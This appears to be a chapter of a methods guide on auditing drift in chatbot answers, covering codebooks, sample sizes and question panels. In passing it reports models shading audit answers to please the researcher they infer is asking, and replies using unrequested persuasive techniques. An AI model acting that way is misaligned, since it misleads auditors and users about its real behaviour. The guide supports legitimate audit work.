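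Hedging covers two variables, uncertain wording and acknowledgment of opposing views, since an answer can be full of "probably" and never mention a counterargument. Anthropic measured the second and found that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of replies and Llama 4 in 31 percent.

Readers need a checklist to score omissions. For rents, an auditor could list each cause that appears in a recent survey of housing economists or in a pilot round of answers from several chatbots. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats omission as part of "asymmetric coverage", or stressing one legitimate perspective or leaving others out when the user has not asked for a one-sided account. In its tests, the three most common forms of bias were asymmetric coverage, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and amplifying the user's charged language.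 The other two of its five measures, dismissing the user's viewpoint and refusing political questions without good reason, were rare.

### Manner of speaking: the FRANZ audit

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI systems address people from different countries. Its framework, FRANZ, scores each answer on four dimensions. *Cultural positioning* is whether the answer takes the stance of an insider or an outsider to the community. *Anthropomorphic cues* are features that make a text sound as if a person wrote it, such as empathy or a personal history. The other two dimensions are generalising language and whether the answer follows the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which require a reply to be reliable, relevant, clear and neither too long nor too short.

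Pawar and colleagues collected 376,350 questions from 57 Reddit forums and assigned them to seven countries and 19 subjects. Three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Ministral 3 (14 billion), answered every question. Judge models then applied about 16 million labels to the 1.1 million answers.

All three models mostly wrote as outsiders, without generalising and without sounding human, but each departed from this in a recognisable way. Ministral took the insider's stance and generalised most often, Gemma kept to Grice's maxims best, and Llama was the most restrained. The differences held up well in smaller groups of questions. In 19 of 21 combinations of country and subject, Ministral generalised most, Gemma next and Llama least.

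The main finding was that answers with an insider's stance were more likely to sound empathetic, validating and emotional, and vice versa, though the strength of this link varied between countries. Generalising language was largely independent of both stance and tone.

That link may partly come from the scoring. A sentence like "I understand how frustrating that is" can count towards both an insider's stance and empathy, and the same model judged both dimensions. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test with a different family of judge models. An auditor who sees two variables rise together should check whether the same phrases account for both increases.

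The rule for generalising language shows how much a single word in a codebook can matter. It has three criteria: a term for a group, such as a nationality; a grammatical form that generalises, such as a bare plural; and the attribution of a lasting trait to the whole group. Under the human checkers' instructions, an answer counts as generalising if one sentence meets *any* of the three. Read literally, this includes "Korean food is popular in Los Angeles". Requiring a sentence to meet all three would exclude that example but still include "Koreans are hard-working". The two checkers accepted only 71 percent of the "generalising" labels they examined, compared with at least 98 percent of the "non-generalising" ones.

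### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A model can argue for a position even when the user only wants information. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. Each post was turned into an opening question, and a language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative, venting or asking for facts. Five models answered, once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be as persuasive as possible, for a total of 40 × 15 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 conversations.

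A judge model then looked for 40 persuasive techniques. With minimal instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies it scored contained at least one. "Logical Appeal" appeared in 68.9 percent of replies and "Framing" in 34.3 percent. "Framing" is just one technique on this list, so it is narrower than Entman's concept. The subject of the conversation affected which techniques appeared more than the user's style did. For example, 53.1 percent of replies in conversations about mental health used encouragement, compared with 19.6 percent overall.

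Poungpeth and colleagues also scored 372 human replies to the original posts. Of these, 63.4 percent contained a technique and 22.6 percent a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. When the models had instructions to persuade, their logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent, while prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7 percent.

These figures do not mean that nearly every reply was manipulative, and Poungpeth and colleagues caution that using a technique does not make a message persuasive. Explanations are also largely meant to give reasons. "Contains any technique" is a poor variable for tracking change because it is already at 99.96 percent and has almost no room to rise. The shares of the individual techniques could still change a good deal.

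Some techniques are also hard for people to recognise consistently. When two expert readers scored 53 model replies, their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 with all decisions pooled, but only 0.60 with each technique weighted equally. This suggests that they disagreed more about the rare techniques. An auditor could merge the hard-to-recognise techniques into broader groups or leave them out.

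### One codebook entry in full

For the adviser's complaint about rents, the most direct variable is the main cause. A first draft of its entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Which cause does the answer present as the most important reason for the rise in rents? |
| Values | Too little building; interest rates; migration to the city; landlords' pricing; other; no main cause |
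| Rule 1 | If the answer ranks causes, with words such as "mainly" or "above all", record the top one, wherever it appears. |
| Rule 2 | If it does not rank them, record the cause with the most sentences. |
| Rule 3 | If causes tie, record "no main cause". Do not use order to break the tie, since a separate variable covers order. |
| Rule 4 | Ignore causes that the answer only reports as someone else's view. |

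Answer A contains the word "mainly", so rule 1 gives "too little building". Under rule 4, the reader ignores the pricing software because only the tenants' groups blame it.

Answer B is harder because two readers can both follow the draft and record different results. The answer does not rank its causes, so rule 2 applies. One reader counts two sentences about landlords' software and one about building, and records "landlords' pricing". Another reader applies rule 4 to the sentence that begins "Prosecutors say". That leaves one sentence for each cause, so rule 3 gives "no main cause".

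The auditor can fix this by adding a sentence to rule 4: "If the answer also gives the cause in its own voice, count the reported sentences about it." Answer B presents landlords' software as one of the "several things", so both readers should now record "landlords' pricing". The auditor then adds Answer B to the codebook as an example, with the reasoning beside it.

Readers can find most such gaps by independently scoring a few dozen pilot answers and discussing every disagreement. If a gap turns up after the audit has begun, the auditor has to rescore the earlier waves under the new rule, which is a good reason to keep the full text of every answer.

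Responsibility needs its own entry, separate from the cause, because an answer that gives interest rates as the cause may not name anyone responsible. For answer A, a reader could record that the city approved too few homes, and for answer B, that landlords set rents together.

### Measuring a change in the mix of explanations

An explanation can change without its slant changing. If a chatbot moves from blaming slow building to blaming interest rates, its score on rent control may stay at 0. The auditor therefore needs to measure the whole mix of causes the chatbot gives.

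*Total variation distance* is a simple one. If $p_i$ is the share of answers with main cause $i$ in the first wave and $q_i$ is its share in the second, the distance is

$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

In the invented rent audit, too little building was the main cause in 65 percent of answers in March and 41 percent in September. Suppose the other answers were divided as follows.

| Main cause | March | September | Change in points |
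|---|---|---|---|
| Too little building | 65% | 41% | −24 |
| Interest rates | 12% | 22% | +10 |
| Migration to the city | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Landlords' pricing | 6% | 17% | +11 |
| Other or no main cause | 7% | 8% | +1 |

The absolute changes add up to 48 points, and half of that is 24, which gives a distance of 0.24. This means at least 24 percent of the March answers would have to switch to another cause to produce the September mix. A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no cause in common.

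The distance does not show which way the mix shifted, so an auditor should publish the table along with it. It is also never negative, so random variation does not average out to zero. With 200 answers per wave and the March mix, a system that had not changed would show an average distance of about 0.06.

The distance also depends on the categories. If the codebook grouped slow building and landlords' pricing as "local housing market", the combined share would fall by only 13 points and the distance would be 0.13. Merging categories can never increase the distance, and it can hide the change the adviser noticed. But if the categories are too fine, readers will disagree about which one applies, and many categories will be nearly empty.

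Most answers give more than one cause. If readers record them all, the shares add up to more than 100 percent and the formula no longer has its simple meaning. Readers can instead divide each answer among its causes, for instance by the number of sentences about each, so that the answer still counts as one.

The categories can also be general kinds of cause rather than specific causes. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) sorted language models' explanations of people's successes and failures into two internal causes, effort and ability, and two external ones, luck and the difficulty of the task. The mix varied by model and by who the person was. Models gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure.

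The kind of cause given for a problem can affect decisions as well as opinions. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had 14 models allocate money to people in need. On average, people whose need had structural causes received $469 more than those who had caused it themselves. That second group received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause. These gaps were several times larger than those between demographic groups. If one system summarises a case and another decides the payment, a drift in the first system's explanations could change the amount.

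Explanation and slant overlap. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which studies political leanings in fine-tuned models, lists an emphasis on structural explanations for inequality as an ideological marker. But a structural explanation may also be correct. An auditor who scores it as slant cannot tell whether the system's political leaning has changed or it has picked up new evidence about causes, so it is better to record explanation and slant separately.

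### Compared with what?

An auditor of the rent answers can judge a figure such as 41 percent against any of five main reference points.

The adviser's complaint is about change, so the obvious reference is an earlier wave of answers. The auditor already has the March answers, scored under the same rules, and nobody has to agree on what a fair answer would be. But the March answers may themselves have been lopsided, in which case the drift could be an improvement. A system that ignored important news all summer would also look stable, even though its answers should have changed.

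Comparing a system with others can help with the second problem. If five chatbots all start to mention interest rates in July, the news is the likely reason, but a change in only one suggests that its maker changed something. In Anthropic's evaluation, four models from three companies scored between 94 and 97 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66, so Llama 4 stood out. Other systems are an imperfect reference because they may all lean the same way, and their makers keep changing them too.

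Expert opinion is a standard from outside the industry, and probably the best one available for questions about causes. If 40 percent of housing economists name too little building as the main cause and a chatbot does so 65 percent of the time, the difference needs explaining. But expert surveys go out of date, and expertise cannot settle how to weigh a tenant's security against a landlord's property rights.

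For questions of value, an auditor can use the range of political opinion instead. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models' answers with politicians' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Scoring a model against a party's average answers instead of its individual members' answers changed the level of agreement by 3 to 8 percentage points but not the direction of the left-to-right pattern. More broadly, the paper concludes that a model's measured political bias depends on the instrument.

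The last candidate reference is an ideal of neutrality. OpenAI wrote reference answers to about 500 questions to illustrate its standard of objectivity. It scores bias from 0 to 1, and even the reference answers score above zero. An ideal lets an auditor say that an answer is biased, which no other reference allows alone, but someone has to define the ideal.

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can define neutrality without taking a side, because the moderate view between left and right is itself a political position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that even a neutral point set by measurement moves with the language of the question, which accounted for five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model.

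Fisher and colleagues still see a point in measurement. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it, such as presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling a biased answer as biased.

An audit of change can do with even less. Suppose the true slant of the answers is $s_1$ in March and $s_2$ in September, and the auditor has put the zero of the scale in the wrong place by an unknown amount $b$. The measured change is

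$$(s_2+b)-(s_1+b)=s_2-s_1,$$

so the error cancels out. People could measure a warm day against a cold one long before anyone had located absolute zero.

The error cancels only if $b$ stays the same, which requires the same questions, languages, codebook and scoring in both waves. The meaning of the scale can also change. If the city adopts rent control in July, an answer in September that merely describes the law may look like support for it. The subtraction shows that the answers moved half a point towards rent control, but not whether they should have. For the adviser's complaint, the earlier wave should be the main reference, with other chatbots as a check on the effect of the news. If the auditor also wants to judge whether the new mix is better, a recent survey of economists would be a useful addition.

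### Fixing the variables and finding new ones

An auditor should choose the variables, write the codebook and name the reference point before seeing the answers, because someone who reads two sets of texts looking for a difference will usually find one. An auditor who writes the codebook afterwards can also end up fitting it to the data, since a small adjustment to rule 2 or rule 4 might make a slight change in main causes look large. Testing many variables creates a related statistical problem, which is discussed in "Telling a real change from random variation".

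Simply reading outputs is an unreliable way to find systematic differences between them. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 50 online participants two groups of ten short texts about a harvest. One group came from a request about Kansas and the other from a request about Kenya, so the only systematic difference was in the crops. Without help, only 25 percent noticed the crops, and 54 percent reported other differences that were not systematic.

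However, fixed variables miss patterns they weren't designed to record. A codebook about causes and remedies, for example, would not capture a chatbot starting to answer every rent question with a table.

Several tools look for such surprises automatically. Hedderich and colleagues' tool, Spotlight, searches two sets of outputs for words or groups of words that are systematically more common in one. In stories about a doctor named Li, it flagged "she" after a change from Llama 2 to a newer version, and a count showed that the share of female doctors had risen from 56 to 79 percent. After a change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, more than 60 percent of the stories about a doctor's day mentioned oatmeal for breakfast.

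*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing in plain English how systems' answers differ. In the first, a language model lists the differences between paired answers and groups those that recur. In the second, a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into interpretable features. Both methods need only the outputs of the systems being compared. When applied to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both detected an increase in answers with tables, from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, which Google had not documented.

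A difference that a program proposes still needs a test on new material. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that includes this test. The method groups related prompts, collects answers from the original and the changed model, and sets some of the prompts aside. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the remaining prompts and proposes a difference. Another language model, which is not told which model produced each answer, uses that description to score answers to the prompts set aside. The method keeps a proposed difference only if the scores separate the original model's answers from the changed model's well enough, after a correction for the number of proposals.

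Pope and colleagues tested the method on changes they made themselves by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. They did four runs for each persona. At least one group of prompts on a different theme always yielded a correct description, and on average 65 percent of such groups did.

These tools also miss things. Kempf and colleagues tested theirs on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither approach found the assumption, because it hardly ever appeared in the answers to their prompts. In one of Hedderich and colleagues' tests, the search method they chose for Spotlight missed a shift from 50 to 60 percent male doctors, although it caught larger ones. The drift in framing in the previous section was the same size, so an empty result from an exploratory search is no reason to drop a fixed variable.

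In the rent audit, the auditor could reserve half of the question panel for confirmation and use a tool to explore the answers to the other half. The panel has to be split by question because two answers to the same question are so alike that the second would be a weak test of an idea drawn from the first. Suppose the tool finds signs that the September answers give tenants more advice on negotiating with landlords. The auditor writes a codebook entry for that variable, and readers who do not know the dates score the March and September answers to the reserved questions. If the difference also appears in those answers, the auditor adds the variable to the codebook for later waves and reports it separately from those fixed at the start.

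## Choosing the questions, the repetitions and the timetable

An auditor checking the chatbot's answers about rent can't ask everything a tenant might ask, so they have to choose and word a set of questions, then decide how many times to ask each one, how often to return and when to stop. These choices determine how widely the result applies and how small a change the audit can detect.

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues wrote 573 questions about the presidential election and 22 versions of each, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They also added 32 unrelated questions. Between 23 July and 12 November 2024 they sent the prompts to 12 models, most of them nearly every day. The study cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

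### What the questions stand for

A panel of questions about housing could represent what tenants type into chatbots or the issues in the public debate about housing, whether or not anyone asks chatbots about them. A drift in answers about planning appeals might matter for the debate but affect hardly any tenants.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of building prompts from real requests. Röttger and colleagues gathered 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real chatbot conversations and filtered out those that were not in English or were clearly irrelevant. A language model then picked out 32,100 messages about political issues, and a program grouped similar ones into clusters. After discarding spam and other unusable clusters, they had 212 issues. Separately, four annotators turned real requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by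 replacing the subject with a blank, keeping even the spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, so the full set contains 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. Their own tests used a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts.

Röttger and colleagues suggest using the same procedure for requests for information, which would cover the rent questions. The clusters held between 15 and 540 messages, but each became a single issue, so an average over issues gives a rare subject the same weight as a common one. To describe what a typical tenant reads, an auditor should draw questions in proportion to how often people ask them.

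Panels about public debate usually start from a list of topics. Dai and colleagues collected over 3,000 Wikipedia pages on their 421 topics, and *Changing Tunes* (2026) derived 200 questions on 12 political topics from real changes in regulation. Cen and colleagues took their election issues from surveys of what mattered most to voters. A list guarantees that an important but unpopular subject appears in the panel, but the result applies only to subjects somebody thought to list.

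When questions are borrowed from political questionnaires, a system may also infer from the wording that a researcher is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audit scores may reflect the model's attempt to accommodate that researcher as well as its usual leaning. Röttger and colleagues also cite research in which models took different positions in multiple-choice tests than in open answers. The panel should include questions worded as people would probably type them, such as a tenant asking "why is my rent going up again".

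### A test with only one right answer

A lopsided set of questions can mislead, as *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) illustrates. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. In the study's first version, GPT-4 got 97.6 percent of 500 numbers right in March and 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

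The test comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4 used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, but a test containing only primes could not distinguish that change from a lost ability to identify primes.

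The revised study by Chen and colleagues uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and the June version called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite. The March version looks fairly competent on this test, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that on theirs it was guessing, like the June version. The results differ because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and the March version could recognise even numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, which removed the easy cases.

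A housing panel could fail in the same way. If every question invites criticism of landlords, a chatbot that has only become more agreeable will seem to have developed a slant against them. The auditor can guard against this by pairing "Why are landlords so greedy?" with a question that leans the other way, such as "Why do tenants' groups block new flats?" Greater agreeableness would move the slant scores of the two answers in opposite directions, while a real change of slant would move them in the same direction.

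### Questions that should stay still and questions that may move

The chatbot's answers about rent may change because the chatbot or the housing market has changed. Cen and colleagues prepared for this by mixing three types of question.

| Type | Number | What can change the answers | Example from the election study | Possible rent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-insensitive | 158 | Mainly changes to the system | What was the debate about healthcare before 2024? | Why did rents rise in the 2010s? |
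| Time-sensitive | 415 | Changes to the system, and events | Which candidate do voters trust most on the economy? | Why have rents gone up this year? |
| Baseline | 32 | Changes to the system as a whole | A school arithmetic problem | A school arithmetic problem |

Cen and colleagues call the first two types "endogenous" and "exogenous". If the answers to all three types change together, the company has probably changed the whole system. If the answers to the election questions change but the baseline doesn't, a change in how the system handles elections is more likely. If only the answers to the time-sensitive questions change, the news is the first explanation to consider.

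The results included sudden steps, gradual drifts and irregular variation. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October and stayed that way, which matches an update from one model version to another. A step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once and has no known explanation. One of the affected models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a locked version, and two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their systems on the same day. A change in the study's own equipment seems at least as likely. The irregular variation was greater in some models, such as Gemini 1.0 Pro, than in others, and it occurred even though the temperature was 0 and the models had no web access.

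Many of the steps were slight. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its answer to one question by saying that it was not possible to predict vote shares accurately. Afterwards, it began by apologizing for being unable to predict them. Cen and colleagues tracked the answers by embedding distance, a numerical measure of how much two texts differ (see "Scoring the answers and keeping the scoring constant"). This distance can shift when a new stock phrase appears in many answers, even if their content hardly changes.

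The three types of question did not fully separate the causes either. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to time-sensitive questions changed, while its answers to time-insensitive ones did not. This pattern would normally suggest that the news had caused the change, but the model had no internet access. Cen and colleagues conclude that something in the system had changed and that it mostly affected questions about the current election. Auditors should query a system both with and without web search where possible, as Cen and colleagues did for three models.

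To limit costs, they cut off every answer after 128 tokens, which distorted the results. Many answers from the models with web search had only restated the question by then, which made them look more alike than they were. Around mid-October, more of GPT-4o's answers were incomplete, which may have caused an apparent sudden change in the results.

### Wordings and the order of questions

Of the 22 forms of each election question, one was plain and the others added a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". These additions test how the answer depends on the user or the instructions. When "a Republican" asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Republican priorities near the start, while for "a Democrat" it began with Democratic support for wider access. The additions made the study 22 times as large, so they are worth including only if the auditor wants to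 measure these effects.

Paraphrases have a different purpose, which is to represent the many ways tenants ask the same thing. If the claim is about the rent question in general, asking five wordings five times each is a better use of 25 requests than asking one wording 25 times. The auditor should choose the wordings before the first wave and not change them afterwards.

This also applies to the order of questions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* tracked chatbots' scores for political measures over 30 days in 2026. Each prompt contained a whole list of measures, in an order that was the same for both runs on a given day and changed overnight. Scores for presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between runs on the same day, and the study attributes most of this increase to the reshuffling.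 Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's, whose system changed during the month. An auditor who overlooked the reshuffling could have mistaken its effect for weeks of drift. It is safest to ask each question in a separate, new conversation.

### How many answers a wave needs

The number of answers depends on the smallest change the auditor wants to detect and on two tolerances for error. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of declaring a change when there is none (the significance level) and wants at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size (the power). If a share moves from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and all answers are independent, each wave needs

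$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. For the drift in framing from 50 to 60 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385.

For an average score such as slant, the formula is $n = 2(1.96+0.84)^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the change in standard deviations.

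| Change to detect | Independent answers per wave |
|---|---|
| Share from 50 to 70 percent | 91 |
| Share from 50 to 60 percent | 385 |
| Share from 50 to 55 percent | 1,562 |
| Average score by 0.20 standard deviations | 392 |
| Average score by 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. The 200 answers per wave in the earlier rent example are enough to reliably detect a change of about 14 points, so they were enough for the fall from 65 to 41 percent but would not be enough for a drift of 10 points.

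### Why 1,500 answers can be worth 259

Suppose the auditor writes 60 housing questions and asks each one 25 times, for a total of 1,500 answers. The auditor can't treat this as almost four times the 385 needed, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Some questions nearly always elicit the planning framing and others hardly ever do. The 24 extra answers to a question help the auditor estimate how often that question elicits the framing, but they provide no information about the housing questions the auditor left out.

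Survey researchers have a correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish. If $m$ is the number of questions, $k$ the number of answers to each and $\rho$ the correlation between answers to the same question, the sample is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+\rho(k-1)}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.8, and 1,500/5.8 is about 259. That falls short of 385. The same 1,500 requests are worth far more when the auditor spreads them over more questions.

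| Questions | Answers to each | Worth, at correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 259 |
| 150 | 10 | 536 |
| 300 | 5 | 833 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |

More repetition can't make the panel of 60 questions adequate, because however many times the auditor asks them, the answers will never provide more information than 60/0.2 = 300 independent answers would.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the real figure could be much higher. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, analysed how many brands three AI systems named in answers to 250 questions, each asked five times. Differences between combinations of system and question accounted for 83.8 percent of the variance. With a correlation that high, 60 questions asked 25 times each would be worth only about 71 independent answers. Framing may behave differently from brand counts, so the auditor should estimate the correlation from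 a pilot round.

Different wordings of the same question also form a group. The 12,606 election prompts are wordings of 573 questions, and the effective number is smaller still because many questions differ only in the name of a state, a candidate or an issue. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups made the standard error about three times as large in one reading test and almost twice as large in a set of arithmetic problems translated into several languages. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can make this correction by resampling whole groups of answers instead of single answers.

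### When a fixed panel escapes the penalty

The calculation above assumes that the auditor wants to estimate a share for housing questions in general. An audit of change can often do better by asking the same questions in both waves and comparing each question's results across the two. If a question about pricing software elicits the landlord framing 90 percent of the time in both March and September, its unusually high rate does not distort the estimate of change.

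Miller gives the formula for this paired comparison. With $m$ questions and $k$ answers to each in both waves, the smallest change the auditor can detect with 80 percent power is

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/k}{m}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance among repeated answers to one question, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the *change* across questions. For a share near 50 percent, the total variance is 0.25. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, then 0.05 of that variance is between questions and 0.20 is within them, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.20. If the questions' March and September averages have a correlation of 0.9, then $\omega^2$ is 2 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

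| Design, with 60 questions asked 25 times per wave | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| New questions in each wave, conclusion about housing questions in general | 12.3 points |
| Same questions in each wave, conclusion about housing questions in general | 5.8 points |
| Same questions in each wave, conclusion about these 60 only | 4.6 points |

The last row has no $\omega^2$ term because the auditor is not generalising beyond these 60 questions. If the claim is only that the chatbot's answers to them have changed, the repetitions count in full. This is a good claim if the panel contains the questions that matter most, but the auditor has to state that it is limited to the panel.

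The advantage shrinks when a change affects only some questions. A new filter on questions about evictions might change five answers drastically and leave the other 55 unchanged, which would make $\omega^2$ much larger. Sixty questions are also close to the minimum for these methods. *GYROval* cites a common threshold of about 50 groups, below which the usual formulas tend to understate the uncertainty.

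### How many times to ask each question

Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, based on their preliminary research. Żatuchin's figures suggest that this is about right for comparing one system's answers to a single question under two conditions. In simulations, an auditor needed 15 to 25 answers per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a large difference. Telling the 250 questions apart by their average number of brands took only one or two answers to each.

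Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot instead of a fixed number. The auditor estimates the variance within questions and the variance between them, divides the first by the second, and multiplies by 4. In the rent example, this gives 4 × 0.20/0.05 = 16 answers per question, enough for 80 percent of the variation in the question averages to reflect real differences between questions. Five versions of one gift question differed so little that the estimate was 56 answers, but the data were compatible with any number from 19 upwards. Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the protocol. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers, but Żatuchin withdrew them after it turned out that they were based on synthetic data.

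An auditor who cares about the average over the whole panel should usually spend extra money on new questions rather than on repetitions. Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third, and collecting six reduces it by five-ninths. No amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

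Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to try to remove random variation more cheaply, unless the auditor wants to study the system at that temperature. Cen and colleagues used this setting to make their results reproducible. Suppose the chance that an answer starts with slow building falls gradually from 55 to 45 percent, while the chance that it starts with interest rates rises from 45 to 55 percent. At temperature 0, the system would start with slow building every time until the two chances were equal, then switch to interest rates. The audit would show a sudden change instead of a gradual drift, and no change before the switch.

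These numbers are affordable for a single-topic audit. Żatuchin assumes an average price of half a cent per request through programming interfaces, so a wave of 1,500 answers from one system would cost $7.50. Web search and long answers would raise the price, and paying people to check the scores will probably cost more than the answers. The election study was expensive because it ran hundreds of questions in 22 forms on 12 models for months.

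### Keeping the questions or replacing them

A fixed panel of questions can detect smaller changes, but its questions can become outdated. Two days after Joe Biden left the presidential race, Cen and colleagues added questions about Kamala Harris. They kept the questions about Biden because dropping them would have broken the series. A housing auditor would face the same decision if the city adopted rent control halfway through the year, making a question about whether to adopt it outdated.

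A rotating panel, with new questions in each wave, stays current and covers more of the subject over time. But a difference between waves may come from the change in questions, which is why the rotating panel in the example above could detect only a change of 12.3 points or more.

The auditor can combine the two by keeping 45 of the 60 questions and replacing the other 15 in each wave. Comparing answers to the 45 permanent questions can still detect a change of about 6.7 points, and the other 15 show whether the pattern also appears in newer subjects. When a permanent question has to be replaced, the auditor should ask both the old and new versions for at least one wave, to measure how much the replacement changes the figures.

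### How often and for how long

Some changes last only a few days. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and that refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. In the study of political measures in 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended. On 18 to 21 and 23 to 24 September it gave August 2026 instead, and its scores changed on exactly those days. An auditor who collected answers only on Tuesdays would have missed this change.

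If an audit collects answers one day a week, it has about a 57 percent chance of catching a change that lasts four days. If it collects them one day a month, the chance is about 13 percent. More frequent collection also lets auditors date a change more precisely. Cen and colleagues had answers from 2 and 3 October, so they could match the sudden change in GPT-4o's answers to the update.

Collecting answers more often need not cost more. Asking each of the 60 questions once a day for 25 days produces the same 1,500 answers as asking each one 25 times in one afternoon. The daily figures are noisy, but an auditor can follow them on a control chart (see "Telling a real change from random variation"). Spreading the wave out also prevents one unusual day from determining the whole result. To detect a very slow drift, an auditor need only collect answers for a few days every month or quarter, if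 missing short-lived changes is acceptable.

Duration matters even more for a gradual trend. In the earlier example, the share of one framing rose by half a point a week, and the auditor checked 200 answers weekly. If the answers are independent and the auditor fits a straight line through all the weekly shares, an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise requires about 17 weeks. Doubling the length of the audit from 8 to 16 weeks makes the estimate of the trend almost three times as precise, because there are more points, spread over a longer period. *Changing Tunes* ran weekly for 36 weeks, long enough to include new model releases. It found a small rightward drift in answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, often coinciding with those releases, and more hedging over time.

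An audit should also start well before any event it is meant to study. The election study began collecting answers on 23 July and Harris became the nominee on 5 August, so the study had only two weeks of earlier answers for that comparison. The auditor can plan for known dates such as elections, and add waves when something unexpected happens (see "How long a result holds and when to repeat the audit").

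### Publishing the questions or holding them back

If the housing panel is public, a company can improve its results on the panel without improving its answers to other questions, even if it never trains a model on the panel. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers adapt to a public test whenever they keep the changes that raise the score and discard those that lower it. The paper recommends a private mirror, a second set of tasks made by the same procedure and never released. A gap between a system's results on the two sets may mean that the company tuned the system to the public set, or that the sets were poorly matched.

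*CleanScore* (2026) describes a way to check the matching. The study compared five models' scores on public questions with their scores on fresh versions of the same questions. Since rewriting can itself make a question easier or harder, the study also compared scores on 100 newly written, unpublished control questions with scores on rewritten versions of them. No combination of model and test met the preset criterion for claiming that public exposure had inflated the score. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests covered arithmetic and science, and a company under political pressure may have stronger reasons to tune its model's answers about rents or elections.

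There is also a strong argument for publishing the questions, because outsiders can then check them for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the flaw in the prime-number test because Chen and colleagues had made their experiments easy to reproduce. If the panel is secret, nobody outside the audit can discover that all the questions lean one way. *Know2Guess* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the auditor publishes one set of questions and hides another, refreshes the hidden set from recent sources, and releases it after a delay.

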